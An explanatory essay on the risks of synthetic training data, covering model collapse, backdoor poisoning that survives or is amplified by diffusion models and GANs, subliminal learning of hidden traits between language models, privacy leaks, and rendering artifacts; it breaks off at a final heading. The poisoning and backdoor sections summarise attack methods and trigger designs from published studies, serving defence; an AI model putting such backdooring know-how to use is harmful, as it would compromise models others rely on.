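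In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then gave the model the training text in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it generated 64 more after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colours. Later models generated more of the text that the first model had rated as likely, along with some text that the first model would never have produced.

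Performance fell clearly when Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it in each round. However, they also doubled the number of passes through the data in the second case, so the difference may not be due to the original data alone. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This resembles truncation, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from drift and how much from favouring typical text.

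Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data each time they train a model. They compared replacing the data in every round with accumulating it, by adding each new synthetic dataset to all the earlier data, including the original.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then trained new models on generated stories over several rounds. Test error rose each round when the generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding data also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers tried enlarging the purely synthetic dataset to match. The models still got worse, but more slowly, which suggests that the original data matters as well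 as the quantity. With replacement, error rose faster when the stories were generated at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the original data was synthetic, and its simple stories probably had fewer rare cases to lose than ordinary text.

Diffusion models for the shapes of molecules gave a similar result over eight rounds. The exception was a series of variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, trained on celebrity faces. With replacement, they ended up producing essentially one face. They still declined with accumulation, though much more slowly. The faces in that case continued to vary in major features such as gender, but minor ones such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

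Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explained the difference mathematically for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of $c$, the expected error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c.$$

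If each new batch replaces the old data, its noise adds $c$ to the model's squared error. If the batches accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds only $c/i^2$. The tenth model's squared error is therefore $10c$ with replacement and about $1.55c$ with accumulation.

The same reasoning applies to fog. Suppose the airport starts with 100 real photographs, ten of them foggy, then adds 100 generated pictures in each round and trains on everything. After 100 rounds, the expected variety falls only from 0.09 to 0.0894, and the share of foggy pictures will typically be within two or three points of 10%. That share can't reach zero because the ten foggy photographs are still in the set.

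Keeping the real data protects much less against truncation than against drift, because drift errors are random and partly cancel out, while truncation removes foggy pictures in every round. Suppose the airport accumulates its data in the same way but truncates each batch to haziness scores between −2 and 2. For simplicity, assume that each new generator learns the current share of fog and that clear and foggy pictures keep their original bell curves. Fog would then fall from 10% of the accumulated set to about 1.5% after ten rounds.

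The two groups of researchers agree on more than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues assume in their theory that each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with a fixed number of samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that developers keep all earlier data and that each new synthetic batch is no larger than the first. They also judge the result by average test error, which can stay low while a rare group disappears. Shumailov and colleagues themselves concluded that developers must preserve access to the original data. The two groups still disagree, largely about which assumption better describes the future web.

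### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2024 reply, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with StyleGAN2, the FID score (lower is better) doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because quality had fallen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because quality had stopped falling. Their bound for linear regression allows the error to rise by 64%, which would also be collapse if any loss of quality counts.

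*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also uses a demanding definition of collapse. It shows that, for a regression model, adding more data can stop improving performance if even 1% of the training data is synthetic. This is consistent with the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error can stop falling without growing out of control. But the result of Dohmatob and colleagues is more relevant to a developer who expects a bigger synthetic dataset to keep improving the detector.

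A developer with limited computing power may keep all the data but train on only part of it. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using the data and found that performance declined slowly instead of collapsing when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of everything accumulated so far. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that training on all the accumulated data can include so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on the real data. An airport's model could therefore avoid collapse and still perform worse than one trained only on the airport's photographs.

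The kind of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers a single round of language model training. Synthetic text that rephrased existing documents mostly helped, but textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made performance worse, even when mixed with plenty of natural text.

By 2026, researchers had proved that mixing in real data reduces collapse for a wide range of simple models, including linear models and Gaussians, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) recounts. It doesn't remove every error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses diffusion models that receive a fixed share of fresh real data in every round, and identifies four sources of error. One of them alone is enough to make the models drift progressively away from the real distribution. (It is also called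 truncation, but it is not the GAN setting of that name.)

The fog example illustrates how fresh data can balance a steady error. Suppose half of each round's training set is new photographs and the other half comes from the previous generator, truncated to scores between −2 and 2. The share of fog in the training set then settles at about 5.5%, well below the original 10%. If new photographs make up only a tenth of each set, fog settles at about 1.2%.

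Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* that a rare group can also lose its typical examples without becoming less common. They trained generators on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round combined fresh real pictures with output from the previous generator, some of which the researchers had randomly disturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had changed pictures of other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical. Each training set had only 128 pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger sets. An airport that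 only counted foggy pictures could similarly find the right number and miss that the generator had replaced dense fog with haze.

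## Poisoned and private records that pass through a generator

Suppose the airport finds 10,000 drone photographs on a public website but doesn't trust them. It could train a generator on them, delete them and keep only the generated pictures, which no outsider has handled. A developer with confidential records might also train a generator on them and publish the generated records instead. Both plans assume that the poison or private information won't carry over into the generated data.

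Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, express a related hope for language models. A laboratory could generate text from a small, carefully chosen collection instead of scraping the web, where attackers can plant material. They report no experiments and warn that attackers may also try to introduce subtle biases into the curated process. The airport's plan is riskier because its generator would learn from the untrusted photographs, including any triggers in them.

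### What a poisoned diffusion model produces

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested this with diffusion models, whereas the NCSC names GANs. Their attacker could change the training data but not the training process. One of their datasets was ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet. They added a small black-and-white square to pictures from every class except garbage truck, and relabelled those pictures "garbage truck".

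They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on the poisoned set and requested 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the output was as follows:

| | Shows a garbage truck | Shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 19.4% | 54.0% |
| Without the square | 26.1% | 0.5% |

In all, 73.4% of the pictures carried the trigger. Pictures for the other nine prompts were about as good as those from a clean model (FID scores of 22.88 and 22.91), so a developer who checked only general quality would not have noticed anything wrong.

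It is tempting to compare the 73.4% with the 10% of the training set that was poisoned. But every poisoned picture had the garbage-truck label, so triggers were much more common among the training pictures with that label. If an attacker poisons a share $p$ of the pictures outside the target class, and there are $k$ classes of equal size, the trigger's share of the pictures labelled as the target is

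$$p_t = \frac{p(k-1)}{p(k-1)+1}.$$

For ten classes and a $p$ of 10%, this is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The generator therefore increased the trigger's share from roughly half to nearly three quarters. The increase was larger on Caltech15, a set of 15 classes with 200 pictures each:

| Training set | Poisoned share | Trigger share in training pictures with the target label | Trigger share in generated pictures |
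|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% |

Truncation makes common kinds of picture more common, but on ImageNette the trigger was in the minority and still became more common. One plausible reason is that the model easily associates the square with its prompt, because the square is simple, always looks the same and appears only with that prompt. Classifier-free guidance then strengthens whatever the model associates with a prompt. Maluleke and colleagues had suggested testing whether guidance amplifies skews in diffusion models, and Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance did produce more triggers, especially when more of the data was poisoned.

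The amplification also occurred when the labels were correct. When Pan and colleagues poisoned only pictures that belonged to the target class, the trigger was again more common in the output than in the training data, although every picture matched its prompt.

### When generation removes the poison

Pan and colleagues also found that training on generated pictures can stop an attack from working. They trained one classifier on the original poisoned dataset and another on the same number of generated pictures, then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that a classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. With 1% of ImageNette poisoned, the rate was 87.1% for the classifier trained on the original data and 0.65% for the one trained on generated data.

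Other triggers and poisoning levels gave very different results. These triggers included a faint cartoon blended into the whole image and a slight warping of the image.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success, original data | Attack success, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 1% | 87.1% | 0.65% |
| ImageNette, square | 2% | 98.2% | 14.5% |
| ImageNette, square | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
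| ImageNette, cartoon | 5% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warping | 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 5% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, cartoon | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, warping | 5% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

The attack weakened in every case, but on Caltech15 the cartoon still worked nearly half the time with only 1% of the data poisoned. The type of classifier also mattered. With 5% of ImageNette poisoned by the square, two other common designs trained on generated pictures had attack success rates above 70%.

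The classifiers also became less accurate on ordinary pictures. With 1% poisoning, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ImageNette with the square, and from 99.8% to 91.0% on Caltech15 with the cartoon. The ImageNette classifier made about five times as many mistakes.

The cleaning works because the generator can learn a picture's subject and its trigger separately. With 1% of ImageNette poisoned, about 8% of the pictures labelled "garbage truck" show something else with a square on it, and the rest show real trucks. The generator learns that pictures with this label nearly always show a truck and sometimes have a square, so it draws trucks with squares on them, and the attacker's label is correct for these new pictures.

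In the original data, a church with a square is labelled "garbage truck", and the square is the only thing in the picture that explains the label. In the generated data, the truck explains the label, so a classifier has much less need to rely on the square.

With more poison, the generator also learns the wrong subjects. At 5% poisoning on ImageNette, 33.8% of the pictures generated for "garbage truck" had the square and showed something else, while 16.4% had the square and showed a truck. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition. An airport that has just downloaded 10,000 photographs wouldn't know whether 1% or 5% of them were poisoned, so it couldn't predict how well generating new pictures would clean the data.

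### Using the generated pictures to find the poison

Amplification can help a developer find poisoned data. Pan and colleagues ran three existing poison detectors on the original training pictures and on the generated ones. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

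All three detectors scored higher on the generated pictures than on the originals in every combination of dataset, trigger and poisoning level, though the gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.252. The largest gain was on Caltech15, where one detector rose from 0.551, which is close to guessing, to 0.803.

AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the pictures are poisoned, so having more triggers cannot by itself explain the gain. The poisoned pictures must have been easier to tell apart from clean ones. Having more of them also helps in other ways, because a larger share of the detector's alarms will be correct, and a person looking through a small sample is more likely to see the same odd square several times.

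The airport could therefore train a generator on the untrusted photographs as a test and discard its output. This takes a lot of computation, since each of the training runs took about 24 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

### Triggers on correctly labelled pictures

If the attacker never relabels anything, there are no wrong labels for generation to correct. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied triggers designed to work on correctly labelled pictures. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with triggers in one class, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean real pictures and generated ones.

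When every picture in the target class had a simple striped trigger, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% when Lu and colleagues put the same proportion of poison directly into the real data. The classifier was about 94% accurate on normal pictures, slightly better than one trained only on clean real pictures, so an accuracy test would have made the generated data look like an improvement. Two widely used defences, which examine or prune a finished classifier, failed against the versions of the attack that the researchers tested them on.

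Triggers made of fine detail passed through the generator less well. The success rate of one such trigger, Narcissus, fell from 98.8% to 63.3%. Diffusion models tend to smooth out fine patterns, and many compress pictures before learning from them. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way on pictures with another detailed trigger, the attack worked only 2.5% of the time. They raised this to 46.5% by adapting the trigger and the training, which an attacker could do only by supplying the generator.

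The attack also lost more of its effect through the diffusion model when fewer pictures were poisoned. When only half the target class had the striped trigger, the success rate was 91.4% with direct poisoning and 76.3% through the diffusion model. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that generation cleans lightly poisoned data best. But half of a class is still a large share, and Lu and colleagues don't report results for an attacker who can poison only a few percent of the pictures.

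### GANs and generators from outside suppliers

There is less evidence on GANs. The closest comparison comes from a side experiment in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022), which is mainly about removing backdoors from classifiers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues trained GANs on traffic-sign pictures, some of which carried a nearly invisible trigger. They detected the trigger in none of the generated pictures they examined when 1% or 2% of the training pictures carried it, and in only 2% when half did.

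A GAN that matched its training data perfectly would have put the trigger in half its pictures, and this one fell far short. Chen and colleagues point to earlier findings that GANs leave out complex or rare things. That could be a problem for the airport, because a GAN that drops a rare trigger could also drop rare weather. The experiment used only one type of trigger, and the researchers searched for pictures that a classifier would recognise instead of drawing them at random. The result suggests that GANs may pass on less poison than diffusion models, but nobody should rely on this as a defence.

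An attacker can also tamper with the GAN itself. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first backdoored GANs. The trigger was a change to the list of random numbers that a generator turns into a picture. With ordinary random numbers, the generators produced normal pictures, with FID scores within about 2% of those of clean GANs. With the trigger, they produced pictures from a different distribution chosen by the attacker. The attacker controlled the training, so the result does not show whether poisoned photographs alone would have the same effect.

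*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) explains why a developer might end up with such a generator. Training StyleGAN to produce high-resolution faces can take 40 days on a single graphics processor, so many organisations will download a finished model instead. An attacker can alter a finished model with much less computing power than it took to train.

Inspecting a generator's output may not reveal a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger that has zero probability of appearing among ordinary random inputs. Even a million sample pictures would then all be clean. Rawat and colleagues also examined a generator's structure, parameters and internal activity, looking for parts that stay inactive in normal use. An attacker could get past simple checks, but a combination of checks detected the backdoors.

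The tampered generator that Lu and colleagues studied adds triggers to the training pictures whenever the airport uses it normally, while the kind that Rawat and colleagues studied produces harmful pictures only if someone influences its random inputs. Even so, Rawat and colleagues argue, a company that discovers the backdoor might have to prove that no bad picture ever entered its training data, or withdraw every product built with it. In both cases, an airport that downloads a generator to avoid trusting a supplier of photographs still has to trust the generator's supplier.

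### Poison and hidden traits in generated text

The way developers generate text gives some protection against backdoors that pictures lack. They usually send a language model a large set of questions, and a backdoor stays inactive unless a question contains its trigger. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary poisoning rarely spread from one model to the next through generated text, because the questions seldom contained the trigger or touched on the poisoned topic. Poison designed to also appear in a model's answers to unrelated questions did spread. The protection is a side effect of how developers choose their questions, so they can't rely on it.

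Generated text can also pass on traits that appear nowhere in its content, an effect known as subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
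3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on numbers alone, the student often names cats far more frequently than before. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that similar hidden influence can also spread through code, mathematical reasoning and paraphrased messages.

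Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the student has the parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that made it love cats. On the number prompts, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

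$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the same parameters that produce the teacher's preference for cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently to each parameter change, so this guarantee no longer holds.

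Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. Their student models learned through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model, and the effect disappeared when the adapter was too small or too large, or when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions placed before each question. With one adapter size, 50.4% of a student's answers named wolves when those instructions matched the ones used in training, compared with 12.9% when the researchers left them out and 8.9% before training.

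Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it, though much weaker, between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, and the typical affected student's probability of naming the animal rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and the order of training data, 19% were affected and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Between two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

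Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched the teacher's frequencies. The scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. So in some models most of the signal is in the overall distribution of numbers, and no individual list looks suspicious.

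This makes filtering difficult. Weckbecker and colleagues tried to trace the effect to individual training examples by estimating how much each one had increased the student's preference for the target animal. In one model, their best method worked well for dogs but much less well for elephants. In another model, removing whole examples had almost no reliable effect. The most successful method for individual tokens compared several teachers with preferences for different animals, but a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for can't train those teachers.

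The airport's detector is at little risk from this if it has a different design from the image generator and starts from different parameters. The risk is higher if the airport uses one AI model to label or describe its pictures and trains a smaller model from the same family on the results. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces passed between models that handle both pictures and text, and that the effect grew with the amount of generated training data. Text on many topics may also carry traits further than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that recent work found transfer between different models when the questions covered many subjects.

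### How generated pictures reveal a private photograph

Confidential records pose a similar problem, because a generator that copies its training data well also reproduces the information the developer wanted to hide. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey of methods for generating tables of records, describes the task as a difficult balance between fidelity and privacy.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be damaging even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a generator was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Salem and colleagues describe LOGAN, an early attack on GANs. An attacker who had either the generator or the discriminator could use it to find out whether a given picture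 had been used in training. A discriminator trained on the same 200 photographs thousands of times will probably give them higher scores than new ones.

An attacker can also learn from the generated pictures alone, and unusual records are the most exposed. Suppose one of the airport's 200 photographs shows a restricted hangar behind the drone, and the airport gives a contractor 20,000 generated pictures. Assume that the generator produces each kind of picture in exactly the same proportion as in the original photographs, and that the contractor knows what the other 199 photographs show.

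| Photograph in question | Expected pictures of that kind if it was in the archive | Expected pictures if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| One of 180 with a clear sky | 18,000 | 17,990 |
| One of 20 with fog | 2,000 | 1,910 |
| The only one with the hangar | 100 | 0 |

The number of clear skies would vary by about 42 either way by chance, so the contractor can learn nothing from a difference of 10. A difference of 90 foggy pictures is a fairly strong hint, and a single picture of the hangar is conclusive.

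Releasing fewer pictures helps, but not much for the hangar, because even a set of 200 generated pictures has a 63% chance of including at least one that shows it. A GAN that had lost rare kinds of picture would expose less. A generator with better coverage would produce more valuable data for training on rare events, but that data would also expose more and be riskier to share.

### Why a distance check can miss the leak

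Developers often test for privacy by measuring how close each generated record is to the nearest real one. If few are very close, the developers conclude that the generator hasn't copied anyone's data. This test can catch direct copying, which does happen. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted training images from two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Imagen.

But a picture can reveal private information without being a copy. The generator could show the hangar from a new angle, in different light, with a different drone in front of it, and every such picture would pass the check. The contractor would still know that the hangar was in the archive.

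An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem, since the 100 hangar pictures are only 0.5% of the 20,000. The result depends on the similarity threshold too. Pan and colleagues used software that compares the main features of two pictures and scores identical ones as 1. They noticed striking similarities between pairs that scored as low as 0.3, which a developer might easily have accepted as safe.

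Deleting every generated picture that is too close to a real one can create a new leak. If the remaining pictures show the runway from every camera position except one, someone who knows about the filter could guess that the archive has a photograph taken from the missing position.

Poisoning can make copying worse. When Pan and colleagues put their trigger on duplicated training pictures, the diffusion model's output resembled its training pictures much more closely than when they chose the pictures at random. An attacker who can add data to a shared collection might therefore be able to expose other people's records as well as plant a backdoor.

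### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attack someone will try. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record, and let $M$ be the procedure that trains the generator. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

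$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S],$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. If an attacker starts out thinking that a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the attacker's confidence in the right answer can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This is 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 52.5% when it is 0.1.

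For a neural network, the training program usually caps how far any one photograph can move the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. These methods normally provide a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a tiny probability to the right-hand side. The protection covers everything anyone later does with the generator, so the airport could release 20,000 pictures or 20 million without weakening it.

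The guarantee applies to single records. If ten photographs show the hangar, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 but about 22,000 when it is 1. The same calculation applies to poisoned photographs, because they are records too. Ten of them could make any particular outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but when it is 1, the guarantee offers practically no protection against them.

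The noise distorts rare cases the most. Suppose the airport only wants its generator to learn how many photographs are clear and how many are foggy. A standard method adds random noise to each count with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 14 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. That is a typical error of 8% for the 180 clear photographs, but 70% for the 20 foggy ones. A picture generator has far more to learn than two counts, so it needs correspondingly more data to stay accurate despite the noise.

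A larger archive solves this for fog, because with 20,000 photographs, 2,000 of them foggy, the same noise causes an error of only 0.7%. But the larger archive doesn't help with the single photograph of the hangar. If a generator trained without that photograph would never show a hangar, then under the definition above, a generator trained with it can never show one either, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero is zero.

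## What a game engine puts into its images

If the airport renders its drone pictures in a game engine, images of the restricted hangar can't leak and no stranger's photograph can poison the training data. But rendered pictures have their own faults, which come from the software and the developer's choices.

### From 3D model to training picture

Every object starts as a mesh, a surface made of small flat polygons. If the airport buys 20 drone meshes, its 20,000 pictures will show the same 20 drones from different sides. Research simulators have similarly small collections. *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) describes ISETAuto, which builds 4,000 city scenes from nearly 100 cars, 80 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 3 buses. A detector trained on such images may fail on anything outside the collection. *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception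 Models in Simulation* (2021), which used the driving simulator CARLA, concluded that adapting a model to real pictures probably wouldn't fix its errors on vehicles that look very different from CARLA's.

The engine wraps a flat image called a texture around each mesh, and a small program called a shader calculates how the surface responds to light. Game developers reuse all three. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) used this repetition to label 24,966 frames of Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a commercial game with a large and detailed world. They recorded which mesh, texture and shader produced each pixel. When the annotator labelled one patch, their software gave the same label to every other patch made from the same three resources. As a result, 98.7% of the frames were already more than 90% labelled when the annotator reached them. Over a quarter of the combinations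 appeared in only one frame, so the game still has plenty of variety, but a smaller number of common surfaces presumably fill most of each picture.

Game engines also simplify light, because they have to draw many pictures a second. Richter and colleagues describe the usual method, deferred shading, in which the engine first stores the shape and surface properties of whatever is visible at each pixel, then applies light to those stored values instead of the scene itself. Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene, is more accurate but slower. According to the CARLA study, simulators can't render all materials, lighting and weather equally realistically, and snow is notoriously hard. This is a problem for an airport that needs synthetic pictures of drones in snow because its archive has no real ones.

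A real camera then adds noise, blur and lens distortion, while an engine calculates a clean colour for each pixel unless someone programs these effects. GTA V does distort its pictures slightly, but Richter and colleagues left that step out so that their labels would line up with the pixels. Small differences between cameras can greatly affect how well a detector works. Liu and colleagues simulated different sensors and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A car detector trained on black-and-white pictures with 256 brightness levels scored 0.79 on similar pictures but 0.62 on pictures with 1,024 levels. Changing the sensor's colour filters made almost no difference.

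The developer also chooses what the scene contains, and scripts control how things move. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) found in *Driving in the Matrix* that cars in frames from GTA V were spread over a much wider area of the picture than cars in Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs taken mostly in Germany. A script might also keep every drone near the middle of the picture. Realistic movement may matter less when a detector processes only one picture at a time. In the CARLA study, performance was the same whether or not a traffic model controlled the vehicles.

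Finally, the engine produces the labels, which can be more exact than a person's but follow the engine's rules for what counts as an object. *Pallet Detection from Synthetic Data Using Game Engines* (2023), which studied warehouse pallets rendered in Unity, found that the labels matched the pictures to the pixel but left out some parts a person would have labelled. The boxes that GTA V keeps around its cars were too loose for training, so Johnson-Roberson and colleagues tightened them using the game's records of each pixel's class and distance. They also added boxes for cars too far away for the game's physics software to track.

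An engine can label a drone three pixels wide, which a person might never notice. If the airport trains a detector on those labels and tests it on photographs that people labelled, some correct detections will be counted as false alarms. Real datasets also differ in how small an object they label. KITTI, another set of German street photographs, labels only cars above a minimum size, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why detectors trained on it do badly elsewhere.

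### Differences of appearance and differences of content

Suppose a short description $s$ records what is in a scene, such as one drone in fog at dusk, 200 metres away. If $Q$ is the distribution of the rendered pictures, the probability of a picture $x$ is

$$Q(x) = \sum_s Q(s)\,Q(x \mid s).$$

The same formula holds for the real distribution $P$. Rendered data can differ from real data in content, when $Q(s) \neq P(s)$, or in appearance, when $Q(x \mid s) \neq P(x \mid s)$. If 30% of the renders show fog but only 10% of real scenes do, the difference is in content, and the airport can fix it by changing one number in a script. Changing how often fog appears won't help if the difference is in appearance, such as rendered fog that looks like a flat grey film.

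*CARLA2Real* (2024) tested the effect of appearance largely separately from that of content, using software that makes CARLA's images look more realistic. Models trained on the altered images did significantly better on Cityscapes than models trained on the originals, and accuracy more than doubled for some kinds of object. Some differences in content matter more than others. When Liu and colleagues trained a detector on real photographs of city streets, it scored 0.66 on highways, compared with 0.68 for one trained on highways. Detectors trained on daytime images did poorly at night, and vice versa.

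### How a detector learns a shortcut

An engine's too-sharp edges are one example of a shortcut, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that shortcuts lie behind many of deep learning's failures. Rendered data can easily create one. The airport has few photographs of drones but thousands of its empty runway. If a developer therefore trains a model on 10,000 rendered pictures with a drone and 10,000 real photographs without one, the model can label every training image correctly just by detecting whether it was rendered.

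A very simple detector shows what happens next. Let $r$ be +1 for a render and −1 for a photograph, and let $d$ be +1 if the picture contains a drone-like shape and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that the shape gives the right answer for 90% of the training pictures, because some drones are too distant to make out and some birds look like drones. The detector calculates

$$\text{score} = w_r r + w_d d$$

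and reports a drone if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero, so the detector initially gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a drone. In standard training, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the feature multiplied by the detector's error. That average is 0.5 for $r$, and $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4$ for $d$. A real photograph of a clearly visible drone has $r = -1$ and $d = +1$, so its score is now proportional to $-0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$, and the detector misses it.

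More training makes this worse, because the two features disagree only in the 10% of pictures where the shape is misleading, and in those $r$ is always right. The finished detector will correctly classify every new picture of the same two kinds. In the airport's archive it will miss every drone, but it will still be right about 99.8% of the photographs because only one in 500 shows a drone.

A large network uses many features at once, so it will rarely fail this completely. The developer could also break this link by rendering empty runways. But a detector can also learn a shortcut from part of a picture, even when every training picture comes from the same source.

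For *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert made about 6,000 training pictures by cutting household products, such as drink cans and cereal boxes, out of photographs and pasting them into photographs of rooms. They used no game engine, but pasting left a similar flaw, an unnatural edge around every product. They concluded that training made the detector focus on these edges and often ignore what the products looked like.

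They tried several ways of blending the edges and tested each detector on real photographs of kitchens. The scores are average precision as a percentage, averaged over 11 products:

| Training pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which smooths edges and changes the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of blending methods | 72.4 |
| The same scenes repeated with different blending | 73.7 |
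| The same, with extra objects that the detector should ignore | 76.2 |

Smoothing the edges with Poisson blending alone produced a worse detector than leaving them untouched. Showing the same scene with several kinds of edge helped, because no single kind then marks a product. The extra objects have pasted edges too, so a pasted edge no longer indicates something the detector should report. These objects also make the pictures more like cluttered kitchens, which may explain part of the gain.

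*A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) repeated the comparison with four methods. Plain pasting was the worst, the other three were about equally good, and using all four together was significantly better than using any one alone. The studies differ on whether a single blending method can do harm, but both support varying the method.

Dealing with the edges did not make composites as effective as real photographs for training. A detector trained on real photographs from the kitchen dataset scored 86.3, compared with 76.2 for one trained on the best composites. On photographs of different rooms, the scores were 41.9 and 36.5. The real training photographs were also incomplete, because they showed the products from too few angles.

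### What two experiments with a driving game found

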